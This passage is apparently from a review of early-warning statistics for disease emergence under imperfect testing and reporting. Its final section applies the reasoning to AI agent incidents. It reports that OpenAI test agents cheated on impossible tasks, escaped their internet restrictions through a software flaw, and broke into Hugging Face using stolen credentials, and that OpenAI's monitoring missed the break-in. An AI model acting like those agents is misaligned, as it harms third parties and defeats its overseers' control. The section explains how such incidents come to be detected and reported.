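| Variance divided by mean | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Best alert accuracy of any indicator | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

With 100 series in each group, an AUC is typically off by about 0.04 by chance. The slight improvement under steady background illness could be chance, and so could every value in the last column.

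The last row gives the average of the alarm's sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that never sounded an alarm would score 0.5. Even with a perfect test, the score is only 0.72. These scores are best cases, because Arnold and Ferrari tried many combinations of alarm settings for each indicator and kept the one that scored highest on the same simulated series. With heavy rubella, the mean was the best indicator, at 0.60, and an alarm based on the autocovariance rarely sounded in either group. With light rubella, the autocovariance alarm caught about as many emerging series as it did with a perfect test, but it sounded later and gave more false alarms.

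Under heavy rubella, Kendall's tau for the lag-1 autocorrelation averaged 0.45 in the emerging series, higher than the 0.38 with a perfect test. An analyst with a single series would mistake this for a stronger warning. But the AUC was within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected from chance, so the autocorrelation must have risen about as much in the series where measles was not emerging.

Heavy background illness produces 0.7 false positives for every 0.9 true ones on average, whether it is steady or comes in outbreaks, so only the timing of the false positives can explain the different results. Steady false positives add almost the same amount to every window, which leaves Kendall's tau nearly unchanged. Rubella outbreaks raise and lower the indicators as they enter and leave the window, at times unrelated to when measles approaches its threshold. The same happens in the non-emerging series,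 which makes them hard to tell apart from the emerging ones.

How accurate a test needs to be depends on the amount of background rubella. With light rubella, alert accuracy declined only when the test was less than 97% accurate. With heavy rubella, it declined with every step down from a perfect test.

Outbreaks of other diseases can also make conventional alarms less accurate when tests are imperfect. Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and population level uncertainty interact*, simulated an alarm that sounds when the seven-day average of positive tests exceeds a threshold. They scored it by averaging the share of outbreaks it detected and the share of its alarms that fell within an outbreak. When background illness was steady, the alarm scored about 90% with tests that were 85% or 90% accurate, the same as with perfect tests. When the background illness came in heavy rubella-like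 outbreaks, it scored 80% or less with the imperfect tests but stayed near 90% with perfect ones. Testing more patients did not close the gap and sometimes widened it, because it also produced more false positives. At the highest background levels, the alarm based on imperfect tests never switched off.

Delaying a perfect test's results by 14 days reduced accuracy by only about three percentage points. When background cases come in outbreaks, a slow laboratory test is therefore better than a fast but less accurate one. This should be even more true for indicators of slowing down, which track changes over years.

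The choice of test thus depends on the country. According to estimates quoted by Arnold and Ferrari, rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau and about equally common in Botswana, while measles is about 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If every patient with a rash took a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and rubella were the only other cause, about half of the positive results would be false in Guinea-Bissau, a tenth in Botswana and fewer than one in a hundred in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Arnold and Ferrari therefore consider the Democratic Republic of Congo a good candidate for cheaper, less accurate tests if the savings pay for testing more patients. According to *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination*, Médecins Sans Frontières already defines a measles outbreak differently depending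 on whether laboratories have confirmed the cases by finding IgM, an antibody that appears soon after infection.

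## Ten indicators tested with all the faults together

Case reports are usually incomplete and erratic, and are published only as weekly or monthly totals. In a 2018 study, Brett and colleagues tested how well ten indicators could distinguish an emerging disease from one that was not emerging when the data had all these faults at once.

### The simulations

The simulated population has one million people. Infection leaves lasting immunity, and one person a week, on average, catches the disease from outside. R rises from 0 to 1 over 20 years in the emerging series and stays at 0 in the comparison series. Infections last 7 or 30 days, and each report covers a week or a month. The reporting probability ξ takes 21 values between 100% and 1 in 256. The dispersion parameter φ is 100 (nearly regular reporting), 1, or 0.01 (extremely erratic). Each of the 252 combinations has 1,000 emerging and 1,000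 comparison series.

Seven of the ten indicators have appeared in earlier sections: the mean, variance, autocorrelation, autocovariance, decay time, coefficient of variation and index of dispersion (the variance divided by the mean). The other three are the first-differenced variance (the change in variance from one time step to the next), skewness (how lopsided the distribution of counts is) and kurtosis (the weight of extreme counts).

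Reports in these simulations follow a negative binomial distribution at every reporting probability, including 100%. Even under "full reporting", reports therefore match cases only on average, and a week with four cases can easily produce two or six reports.

The table shows each indicator's AUC for weekly case totals of an infection that lasts a week. An AUC near 0 means the indicator reliably falls during emergence.

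| Indicator | Full reporting, φ = 100 | 4.7% reported, φ = 100 | φ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | about 1 | about 1 | above 0.85 |
| First-differenced variance | about 1 | about 1 | about 0.66 |
| Autocorrelation, autocovariance, decay time | 1.000 | 0.831 | poor |
| Index of dispersion | good | falling sharply | about 0.71 at 4.7% reported |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.005 | 0.000 | poor |

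### Mean and variance

The mean and variance separated the two groups almost perfectly at every reporting probability, except when φ was 0.01. In the birth-death-immigration model, expected weekly cases rise from 1 to about 40 over the 20 years, while in the comparison series they stay at 1. If 4.7% of cases are reported, an average emerging series still has about 200 reports, most of them late, and an average comparison series has about 50, spread evenly.

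Kendall's tau also helps because it uses only the order of the values. Multiplying every weekly mean by the same ξ doesn't change their order, so constant underreporting makes the trend in the mean noisier but doesn't change its direction.

Extremely erratic reporting did more harm, especially to monthly totals, where the mean and variance both performed poorly at φ = 0.01. At this level of overdispersion, more than nine in ten periods have no reports, almost regardless of the number of cases. A 20-year monthly series then typically has fewer than 20 nonzero totals, compared with about 50 in a weekly series.

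The comparison is somewhat biased against monthly totals, because Brett and colleagues applied the same φ to monthly reports as to weekly ones. If reporting errors are independent from week to week, adding four similar weekly reports makes φ four times as large, so real monthly totals would be less erratic than the simulated ones.

### Measures of correlation

When reporting was nearly regular and more than a third of cases were reported, the autocorrelation, autocovariance and decay time all had an AUC above 0.77 for both infectious periods and both reporting periods. For weekly totals of a week-long infection, the AUC fell from 1.000 when all cases were reported to 0.831 when 4.7% were.

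The formulas from the earlier sections show why the signal weakens. At 4.7% reporting and φ = 100, the expected autocorrelation is 0.03 at R = 0.5, 0.09 at R = 0.75 and 0.26 at R = 0.9. The main analysis used windows of 69 counts, which give an estimated correlation a random error of about 0.12, so the autocorrelation becomes clearly visible only when R is near 0.9, two years before the end of the 20-year period.

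These measures did worst when the infection lasted 30 days and the reports were weekly. They became unreliable once fewer than about 6% of cases were reported. Brett and colleagues suggested that successive cases in a chain then fall into neighbouring reports less often, but they considered this explanation incomplete. Part of the rest follows from the formula for underreported totals. Underreporting weakens the autocorrelation through the term (1 − R)/(ξλT), and for a given R a longer infection means a lower transmission rate λ, which makes this term larger. At R = 0.9 and 4.7% reporting, the autocorrelation of weekly totals is 0.08 for a 30-day infection, compared with 0.26 for a week-long one. Monthly totals raise the value for the 30-day infection to 0.26.

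The decay time adds no information beyond the autocorrelation in this test. Brett and colleagues calculated it from the lag-1 autocorrelation alone, and it rises whenever that autocorrelation rises, so Kendall's tau is the same for both wherever the decay time is defined. Their count of seven indicators that perform well, out of ten, therefore includes the same evidence twice.

### Indicators that improve when reporting gets worse

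The index of dispersion also performed worse at low reporting probabilities. At 4.7% reporting and φ = 100, its expected value is 1.05 at R = 0 and only 1.46 at R = 0.9, while its random error in a 69-week window is about 0.17. The index did best at the intermediate level of reporting noise, φ = 1, where its expected value rises from 1.14 to 2.4. Erratic reporting adds variance that grows with the square of the mean, so the index rises faster as cases increase. When reporting is even more erratic, the estimates vary too much for this faster rise to help.

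In theory, the coefficient of variation stays constant as R rises, and its AUC was near 0.5 with perfect monthly counts of the infected. But in weekly reports of a week-long infection, it fell so consistently during emergence that its AUC was 0.005 at full reporting and 0.000 at 4.7%. Skewness and kurtosis also fell, although theory predicts that both rise, and at 4.7% reporting they separated the groups almost as well as the coefficient of variation did.

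Brett and colleagues attribute this to reporting noise. If reports scatter around their expected number as in a Poisson process, the coefficient of variation is 1 divided by the square root of that number:

√((1 − R)/(ξνT))

The coefficient falls as R rises. When few cases are reported, reporting noise outweighs the fluctuations of the disease, and the coefficient falls more steeply. With φ = 100 and 4.7% of cases reported, it falls from about 4.7 at R = 0 to 1.8 at R = 0.9. At full reporting it falls from 1.4 to 1.0. If every case produced exactly one report, the coefficient would stay close to 1 at every R, so even the fall at full reporting comes from noise in the reporting model.

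In these conditions the coefficient of variation indirectly measures the average number of reports, so it would also fall if reporting improved. Monthly totals and greater overdispersion both weakened the effect. Brett and colleagues rejected all three indicators because nobody is likely to know the reporting process of an emerging disease well enough to rely on them. For a disease that is disappearing, however, Southall and colleagues report that the coefficient of variation was the indicator least affected by observation error. This is plausible because the coefficient rises as infections become rare, and reporting noise also raises it.

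### Are imperfect data "not a barrier"?

Brett and colleagues concluded that imperfect data are "not a barrier" to early warning for many potentially emerging diseases. Their results support this when the imperfections are constant, because ξ and φ never change within a simulation and every case has the same chance of being reported. Southall and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the indicators on reports that systematically miss certain groups, such as an age group in which the disease is mild.

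The comparison series also makes the task easier, even in the repeat with R constant at 0.5. Both series then start at R = 0.5, but the emerging disease's expected weekly cases rise from 2 to about 57, while the comparison series stays at 2. When Brett and colleagues shortened the emergence to ten years, expected weekly cases still rose to about 40.

A harder comparison would use a disease whose case numbers change without approaching the threshold. According to Southall and colleagues, indicators that perform very well when the comparison disease has steady case numbers can perform poorly when those numbers change. In Arnold and Ferrari's simulations, R could drift upwards in the non-emerging series, and no indicator had an AUC above 0.70 even with a perfect test.

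The third constant is importation, which Brett and colleagues fixed at one case a week to isolate the effects of reporting. They warn that the mean and variance may not be the best indicators when importation is uncertain. For perfect counts, importation does not affect the index of dispersion, the autocorrelation or the decay time.

The unequal windows of the main analysis matter little, since the findings also held with windows of equal duration. A bigger limitation is that Kendall's tau covered all 20 years, up to the moment when R reached 1, and used centred windows, which are impossible in real time. The AUC therefore shows whether the complete series contains a trend, but not how many years before the threshold a health authority could have seen one.

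Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, tested the same ten indicators on a real epidemic with a control group. They used data from eight laboratory populations of *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean, and a gut parasite that spreads poorly in cold water. Four populations stayed at 10°C. The other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and on day 60 reached 12°C, the epidemic threshold estimated from a model of the parasite. Every third day the experimenters tested 12 animals from each population and replaced them with 12 others, including 3 from infected stocks.

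Over the first 60 days, the variance rose significantly in two of the four warmed populations but also in one of the four controls. The mean rose significantly in one population in each group. Many samples contained no infected animals, which made it impossible to calculate the autocorrelation, decay time, skewness or kurtosis.

Jarvis-Cross and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of each condition. With complete counts of infected animals over the same 60 days, the AUC was 0.65–0.67 for the mean and 0.56–0.63 for the variance, depending on the window. When they simulated the sampling of 12 animals every third day, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the mean and 0.46 for the variance, and the trend in the variance reversed.

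Most of the difficulty therefore existed before any data went missing. The approach to the threshold took only two months. The control populations also started almost free of infection and kept receiving infected animals, so infections probably rose there at first too. The experiment shows that a constant reporting process and a constant supply of imported infections are not enough for reliable warning when a disease approaches the threshold quickly. It does not refute the simulations by Brett and colleagues, because a disease that emerges over 20 years gives far more data.

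### Why two studies rank the mean so differently

Brett and colleagues found that imperfect reporting affected the mean and variance less than the other indicators. O'Dea and Drake, in the same year and with nearly the same model of transmission, classed both as poor. The two groups defined a good indicator differently. Brett and colleagues looked for a trend that survives a low but constant reporting probability, while O'Dea and Drake required that the indicator respond to the gap between transmission and removal and that its expected value not depend on the reporting probability.

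The next table shows how much this matters for the example disease (η = 1 per week), starting at R = 0.5 with one imported case a week and an independent 10% chance that each case is reported. The other columns show three separate changes that each raise the mean number of weekly reports fivefold. Only the last change brings the disease closer to the threshold.

| Weekly reports | Start | Imported cases rise to 5 a week | Reporting rises to 50% | R rises to 0.9 |
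|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.22 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.87 |
| Index of dispersion | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.87 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Normalised second factorial moment, F | 1.43 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.87 |
| True decay time (weeks) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The simulations by Brett and colleagues compared a disease that stays at its starting point with one that follows the last column. The mean is hard to outperform there, because it grows a great deal and an analyst can estimate it fairly precisely from few reports. If the comparison group had included diseases with rising importation or better reporting, the mean would have risen steadily in those too, lowering its AUC.

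F avoids the reporting problem, but it falls when importation rises, which could hide a real emergence. O'Dea and Drake also found in their simulations that estimates of F from a single series are too noisy to be useful. The autocorrelation responds to reporting but not to importation. The decay time changes only in the last column, provided the analyst estimates it from several lags, which requires a long series with plenty of reports.

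So the mean and variance are reasonable choices if an authority has good evidence that both reporting and importation have stayed constant, for instance because laboratories kept the same testing rules and travel patterns did not change. Without that evidence, a rise in the mean or variance shows only that more cases are being reported. Neither study tested reporting that was both changing and overdispersed, although real surveillance can have both faults.

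### Patients who see a doctor, patients who do not, and social media

Olajide and colleagues model incomplete data by dividing infected people into a group that sees a doctor and a group that does not, rather than deleting a random share of cases. Eighty percent of newly infected people join the first group. The others recover without seeing a doctor or join it later. The model also tracks the number of social-media posts about the disease, which both healthy and infected people write and share. Posts have no effect on transmission, but they are an extra source of data that might reveal the infections doctors never see.

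The simulated population has 1,000 people, and R passes 1 after 14.5 days. Olajide and colleagues added three kinds of noise: additive, whose size does not depend on the number of people in a group; multiplicative, which grows in proportion to that number; and demographic, which comes from chance in events such as infections and recoveries. They generated 300 series for each kind, with additive and multiplicative noise each tested at three strengths.

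Olajide and colleagues used an unusual definition of a correct warning. In many simulations, infections do not jump until some time after R has passed 1. They located this jump with an algorithm that detects sudden changes in the average, and counted a rise in an indicator before the jump as correct unless it came before R = 1, when they counted it as a false alarm. Brett and colleagues would have counted that early rise, which critical slowing down predicts, as a success, so the AUC values from the two studies are not comparable.

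For patients who saw a doctor, the variance was a better indicator than the autocorrelation. Under the weakest additive noise, it rose before the jump in every series and before the threshold in 42%, which gave an AUC of about 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the autocorrelation. With multiplicative noise, the variance was an almost perfect indicator. Demographic noise made the jump come before the threshold in 70% of series, which Olajide and colleagues had to leave out. In the roughly 90 series that remained for this group, the variance again did better than the autocorrelation.

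Infections among people who did not see a doctor usually jumped earlier than infections among those who did. Tracking them could give earlier warning, but health authorities by definition don't have these counts. Posts were a poor substitute. They jumped before reported infections in every series under weak additive noise, but in only 42% of series under strong additive noise. The variance and autocorrelation of posts performed close to chance in almost every case, with a best AUC of about 0.62. Allowing only patients who saw a doctor to write posts made little difference.

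Several features of the model limit how far these results apply to surveillance. The reported series counts currently infected patients every seven minutes. It isn't added up by week and misses no patients within the reporting group, so it is much closer to perfect data than to case reports. R rises from about 0.11 to 1 in 14.5 days, while someone in the reporting group stays infectious for about 26 days on average. This violates slowing-down theory's assumption that transmission changes little during one infection. The model's death rate of 0.01428 per day implies an average life of 70 days. The same number per year would imply 70 years, so the unit may be a mistake.

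Olajide and colleagues note that they used only one set of disease parameters and assumed that everyone uses social media in the same way. Posts may be a better measure of what people intend to do than of who is ill. Southall and colleagues describe a study of Twitter messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, whose statistics showed slowing down before the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California. Refusing vaccination raises R before anyone falls ill, whereas a post about symptoms can appear only after an infection.

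## Ways to recover the signal, and what they cost

Each remedy for weak or misleading indicators either supplements the series of reports with data from other places, simulated epidemics or outside knowledge of the disease, or requires extra weeks of waiting.

### Averaging over many places

O'Dea and Drake had to average F, the normalised second factorial moment, over 1,000 simulated series before a cut-off of 1.5 could separate low transmission from high. Averaging estimates from n independent places reduces the error to 1/√n of the error of one estimate, because chance errors in different places partly cancel.

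Few diseases have 1,000 parallel series, but a rough calculation suggests that far fewer could be enough. F rises by 0.44 as R goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and single estimates scatter about five times as widely. O'Dea and Drake plot the band that contains the middle 90% of estimates, so the factor of five probably describes its width. If the estimates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is then about 1.5 times the rise. An analyst would need about 19 places for the rise between the start and the end of the decade to be twice its standard error, and about 42 for it to be three times its standard error. If the factor of five is itself the standard deviation, these numbers become 200 and 450. In either case, detecting the rise when R has only reached 0.7 takes more than four times as many places.

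The analyst has to average the indicators rather than add up the counts, because F − 1 in the combined counts of 20 similar places is only a twentieth of its value in each place.

The estimates from different places also have to be independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of them is no more precise than averaging ten independent ones. A new test that every laboratory adopts in the same month raises F everywhere at once, and averaging does not remove that error.

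Averaging does not remove bias either. Under the formula, F passes 1.5 when λ is about 0.57, which is before week 100 of the simulation. The averaged estimates passed 1.5 around week 250. The one-year window accounts for about half a year of the delay. The rest is probably because a slow fluctuation can shift the mean of a whole window instead of adding to the scatter inside it. A health authority would therefore have to use simulations rather than the formula to set its cut-off.

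O'Dea and Drake also tested places that differed, drawing each place's importation and removal rates at random between 0.5 and 1.5 per week and its R from a band 0.1 wide. The averages behaved much as before, but all the places were still approaching the threshold together. If only one place in fifty were doing so, the average F would rise by less than 0.01. O'Dea and Drake call any present use of the method "highly experimental", partly because the model assumes that all chains of transmission share the same parameters. That assumption is reasonable for a small area, but most case reports cover large ones.

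### Training a classifier on simulated epidemics

Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, combined eight indicators into one score. They simulated 10,000 ten-year series of a disease with the latent and infectious periods of mumps. In half of them R drifted up to 1, and in the other half it varied below 1 without a trend. Population size, importation, reporting probability and the starting value of R varied between series, and the reports contained negative binomial noise. Brett and Rohani then used logistic regression to weight the indicators and convert the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold triggers an alarm, and they set the threshold to minimise the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

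The score separated the two groups better than any single indicator, but its AUC on simulated series not used in training was only 0.68. Training treated every week of the ten years alike, including early weeks when R could still be far below 1.

Most of the weight went to skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, the three indicators that Brett and colleagues had rejected two years earlier because their behaviour depends on the reporting process. Kurtosis and the coefficient of variation have negative weights, so the score rises when they fall. None of the three depends on population size, so the same weights work for a town and a country. But the coefficient of variation also falls when more cases are reported, and the reporting probability stayed constant within each training series, so a steady improvement in reporting might raise the score. When Brett and Rohani let several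 other parameters drift along with R, performance dropped.

They then applied the score to real outbreaks, without further fitting.

| Disease and place | Warning before the outbreak | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mumps, England, 2004–05 | About 4 years | Many false alarms in local areas before 2004 |
| Whooping cough, US states, 1980–2000 | Almost all 37 resurgent states above the threshold from 1990 | 30–50% of the 12 other states also above it |
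| Bubonic plague, Madagascar, 2017 | About 30 days | None described |
| Dengue type 2, Puerto Rico, 2006 | 18 months | An earlier alarm in 1998, followed only by a small outbreak |
| Dengue type 3, Puerto Rico, 2008 | About 6 months | Above the threshold from about 1999 to 2004, around one small outbreak |
| Dengue type 1, Puerto Rico, 2007 | None | Missed, because there were no cases before the virus returned |

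The mumps result is the most impressive. Before 2000, an average of 4.6 of 157 local authorities in England were above the threshold each week. At the start of 2004, 23 were above it, and most of those went on to have large outbreaks. The score did not predict how large the outbreaks would be or when they would happen.

The whooping cough alarms would be correct less often in ordinary use, because three quarters of the states studied had a resurgence. Nearly nine in ten alarms were correct, even though up to half of the other states also triggered one. If only one state in ten were heading for a resurgence, and a method caught all of them but wrongly flagged 40% of the rest, about 22% of its alarms would be correct. Brett and Rohani also classed a state as resurgent if its reported cases rose significantly between 1980 and 2000, so an alarm would count as correct even in a state where doctors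 had only begun to report more cases.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but shortens the warning time. Brett and Rohani weighted false alarms and missed outbreaks equally, and note that people could tire of the resulting alarms. They leave the choice of threshold to health authorities, since missing a dengue outbreak does more harm than missing a mumps outbreak.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

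Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore an indicator until it has been high for several periods in a row. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, mention such a rule for variance and autocorrelation together, and Arnold and Ferrari built one into the alarms they tested on simulated measles.

Waiting for several high weeks in a row before raising an alarm prevents fewer false alarms when each week's indicator closely resembles the last. Suppose an indicator is above its cut-off in 5% of weeks when no epidemic is approaching. If the weeks were independent, an alarm after a single high week would be false two or three times a year, and an alarm after three high weeks in a row would be false about once in 160 years. But neighbouring windows overlap, so a high indicator tends to stay high. If each high week has a 90% chance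 of being followed by another, a false alarm begins about once every four years, and waiting for three high weeks in a row prevents only 19% of them. Preventing 95% requires waiting for about 30 high weeks in a row.

If a disease's R rises by 0.04 a year, it rises by only about 0.02 during a 30-week wait, which is negligible. The plague score gave about 30 days of warning, so a 30-week wait would have been useless for plague. The rule has limits even when a disease emerges slowly, because the best alert accuracy Arnold and Ferrari found with a perfect test was 0.72, and that figure already includes the rule's benefit.

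### Measuring the distance to the threshold

Ideally, a health authority would know how far away the threshold is, not only that an indicator is rising. O'Dea and colleagues define this distance as the rate at which a disturbance fades. The rate reaches zero at the threshold and equals η − λ in the birth-death-immigration model. They estimate it with the fit over several lags, which does not require a model of reporting.

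They needed a lot of data. Each estimate used 20 years of weekly counts, so they simulated 40 years and compared the two halves to see whether the distance was shrinking. In principle, an analyst could extend the line through both estimates to predict when the distance will reach zero. If the distance were 0.5 per week in the first 20 years and 0.3 in the next 20, the line would reach zero about 30 years after the middle of the second period.

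O'Dea and colleagues recommend that the record be much longer than the decay time and the interval between counts much shorter. They also show that, below the threshold, the number of susceptible people is a poor warning signal, because it recovers from a disturbance at the pace of births and deaths no matter how close the disease is to spreading by itself.

The alternative is to estimate transmission and reporting together. Tredennick and colleagues did this for measles in four cities in Niger, using weekly reports from 1995 to 2005. Their model tracks people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered. It has 14 estimated parameters, including the importation rate, the reporting probability and the scatter in the reports. They fixed the incubation period at eight days, the infectious period at five days and vaccination coverage at 70%, and took births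 and population sizes from official records.

Diseases with different reporting probabilities can produce identical reports, but setting the infectious period in advance avoids this problem. Large epidemics probably help too, because they use up susceptible people, and the next epidemic can't start until births replace them. The length of that gap gives some indication of how many people were really infected. The largest weekly totals in the four cities ranged from 60 to 1,845 cases. A disease that has not yet emerged infects too few people to have this effect, so the fit would depend almost entirely on the values set in advance.

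Fitting the model also took a lot of computation. Tredennick and colleagues started the search from 5,000 sets of parameter values for each city. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the model to 100 simulated data sets per city, but with only 50 starting points to limit the computing time. The model assumes a constant reporting probability, so better reporting could look like faster transmission.

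They used the fitted models to simulate measles epidemics and test the indicators on realistic data, not as an alarm. Several indicators gave early warning of the return of measles, although they did worse when it returned quickly. A fitted model also gives R directly, so an authority that has one hardly needs the indicators. The indicators are most useful for diseases that nobody understands well enough to model.

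### How much the counts can reveal about R

All these methods draw on the same reports, and statistical theory sets a limit on how precisely any of them can estimate R. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, derive it from the renewal model, in which the expected number of new cases is R × Λ. Λ is the number of past cases, each weighted by how likely it is to be infecting someone now. If R is constant over some period and Λ is added up over that period, the smallest possible standard error of an estimate of R is

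√(R/Λ)

At R = 1, this is 0.32 when Λ is 10 and 0.1 when Λ is 100. Fewer past cases make R less certain with any method.

*Quantifying the information in noisy epidemic curves* (Parag, Donnelly and Zarebski, 2022) extends this to imperfect reports. If a share ρ of infections is reported, the information about R falls to ρ times its full value, and the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√ρ. The table applies this to a year of data on the example disease (η = ν = 1 per week). It assumes analysts know how many people are infectious and which cases are imported, so real estimates would be worse.

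| Share of infections reported | Smallest standard error at R = 0.5 | Smallest standard error at R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.42 |

If a tenth of infections were reported, an estimate of 0.5 would have a range of 0.06 to 0.94 (two standard errors on each side), so a year of such reports cannot show whether the disease is close to the threshold.

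Estimating R requires knowing which cases are imported. The renewal model has no separate term for them. When imported cases keep a disease at a steady level, each week's new cases roughly equal the weighted number of past cases, so an analyst who ignored importation would estimate R as about 1 whatever its true value.

Parag and colleagues measure the quality of reporting over a longer period by the geometric mean of the shares of infections reported, which is lower when reporting is uneven. If an authority reports 10% of infections in half the weeks and 50% in the other half, the ordinary mean is 30% but the geometric mean is 22%. The authority therefore learns about a quarter less than one that steadily reports 30%, even if it knows when the rate changed.

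Delays reduce the information by a second factor in the same way. The newest weekly count of avian influenza outbreaks is only 7.6% complete, so it contains about 7.6% as much information about that week's R as the final count will. Parag and colleagues show that, for a given average delay, it is better to receive most reports quickly and a few very late than to receive all of them after the same moderate delay.

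By the same reasoning, deaths are not necessarily a more reliable guide than cases, even though fewer of them go unreported. If 1% of infected people die, a complete count of deaths contains no more information about R than a case count that includes 1% of infections, and deaths also come later. Parag and colleagues found few situations in which deaths were clearly more informative than cases for COVID-19. For Ebola, which kills a much larger share of the people it infects, deaths were more informative under some conditions.

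### Why a resurgence from few cases is seen late

The dependence on past cases makes a rise in R harder to detect than a fall. Parag and Donnelly give a formula for the probability that R is above 1, given the recent cases. If Λ is 10 and 13 new cases occur, that probability is about 85% under the weak starting assumptions they suggest. If Λ is 100 and 130 new cases occur, the probability is more than 99%, although the relative increase is the same. Authorities usually impose control measures when cases are numerous, so the resulting fall in R shows up quickly. A resurgence usually follows a quiet period, when a few extra cases could easily be due to chance.

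To measure the delay, Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with every case reported immediately. They compared the date when a real-time estimate first showed the change in R with the date when an estimate made with hindsight did. The lag in detecting a resurgence was at least 5–10 times as long as the lag in detecting control, and about as long as the disease's mean generation time, the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. Reporting delays add to this lag. The lag largely disappears when cases are numerous and R rises for most of them.

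These results concern a threshold that the disease has already crossed, and Parag and Donnelly did not test statistics of slowing down. An indicator calculated from the same counts cannot contain more information than the counts. But if R changes slowly, it can use many years of counts, whereas the real-time estimates have to show a change within days or weeks.

Combining the counts of several groups, such as age groups or regions, delays detection further. The overall R is the average of the groups' R values, weighted by Λ. If a group with a tenth of the total Λ has an R of 1.5 and the rest have an R of 0.8, the overall R is 0.87, and the epidemic appears to be shrinking although it is growing in that group. Averaging over places therefore helps only when the places change together.

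*Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* (2023) addresses this with a different summary of the groups, called E, and applies it to six COVID-19 data sets, from places including Israel, Norway and New Zealand, in which resurgences began locally and then spread. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* (2026) argues that E = 1 is a better sign of stability than R = 1, which can hide an early resurgence. It also finds that another common alternative is too sensitive and reacts to chance variation. E needs separate counts for each group, which surveillance systems do not always publish.

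Better corrections for reporting can help, but they need data about the reporting process. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (2025) notes that these data are often unavailable, expensive or late, and that a correction based on wrong assumptions can add bias. Parag and Donnelly consider new kinds of data, such as measurements of virus in wastewater, more promising than further refining the models that process case counts.

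Parag and Donnelly also suggest acting on weaker evidence when cases are few, although this causes more false alarms. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, where they model the decision as a choice between responding and not responding. In their model, underreporting and delay made case data a much weaker basis for deciding when to start an intervention than for deciding when to relax it. While an epidemic declines, the effects of underreporting and delay partly offset each other. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an unnecessary intervention costs, which Parag and Donnelly did not model.

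## How incidents involving AI agents come to be reported

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can act without step-by-step instructions from a person. It can run code, open websites, use passwords and hand work to other agents. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had entered computer systems without authorisation. Anyone looking for a trend in such incidents needs counts over time, which depend on a chain of people, much as case reports of a disease do.

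An incident involving an AI agent is counted only if someone notices the activity, traces it to a particular model and decides to tell others, and a database then records it. Incidents can be lost at every step. The chain is weaker than disease surveillance in one respect, because the company best able to identify an agent is usually the one that was running it, whereas a laboratory that tests for measles did not cause the outbreak.

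### Who sees what

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could turn known software bugs into working attacks. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and had switched off, for the test, some of the safeguards used in its public products. Some agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, and broke into Hugging Face.

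Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent but does not identify the model behind it. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the log did not establish who was responsible. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

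OpenAI had the agents' records, including their written reasoning, but did not know about the break-in. Its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realised that its agents were the attackers.

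The cloud host, Modal Labs, was in the worst position to notice the attack. It rents out computing power, and the agents used a program that one of its customers had left open to the internet without proper security as their base. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had to amend its account to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. To such a host, the attack can look like a customer's program sending and receiving data.

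| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's actions and reasoning, and which model was running | Harm outside its own systems, unless someone looks for it |
| Victim | Intrusions that its monitoring detects | Which model was responsible |
| Cloud host | A customer's account, computing use and traffic | Why the program is sending the traffic |
| Outside tester | The runs it carries out itself | What the developer's agents do elsewhere |

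If somebody runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no records of what it does. A victim could then describe the attack in detail, as Hugging Face did, without anyone being able to match it to a model.

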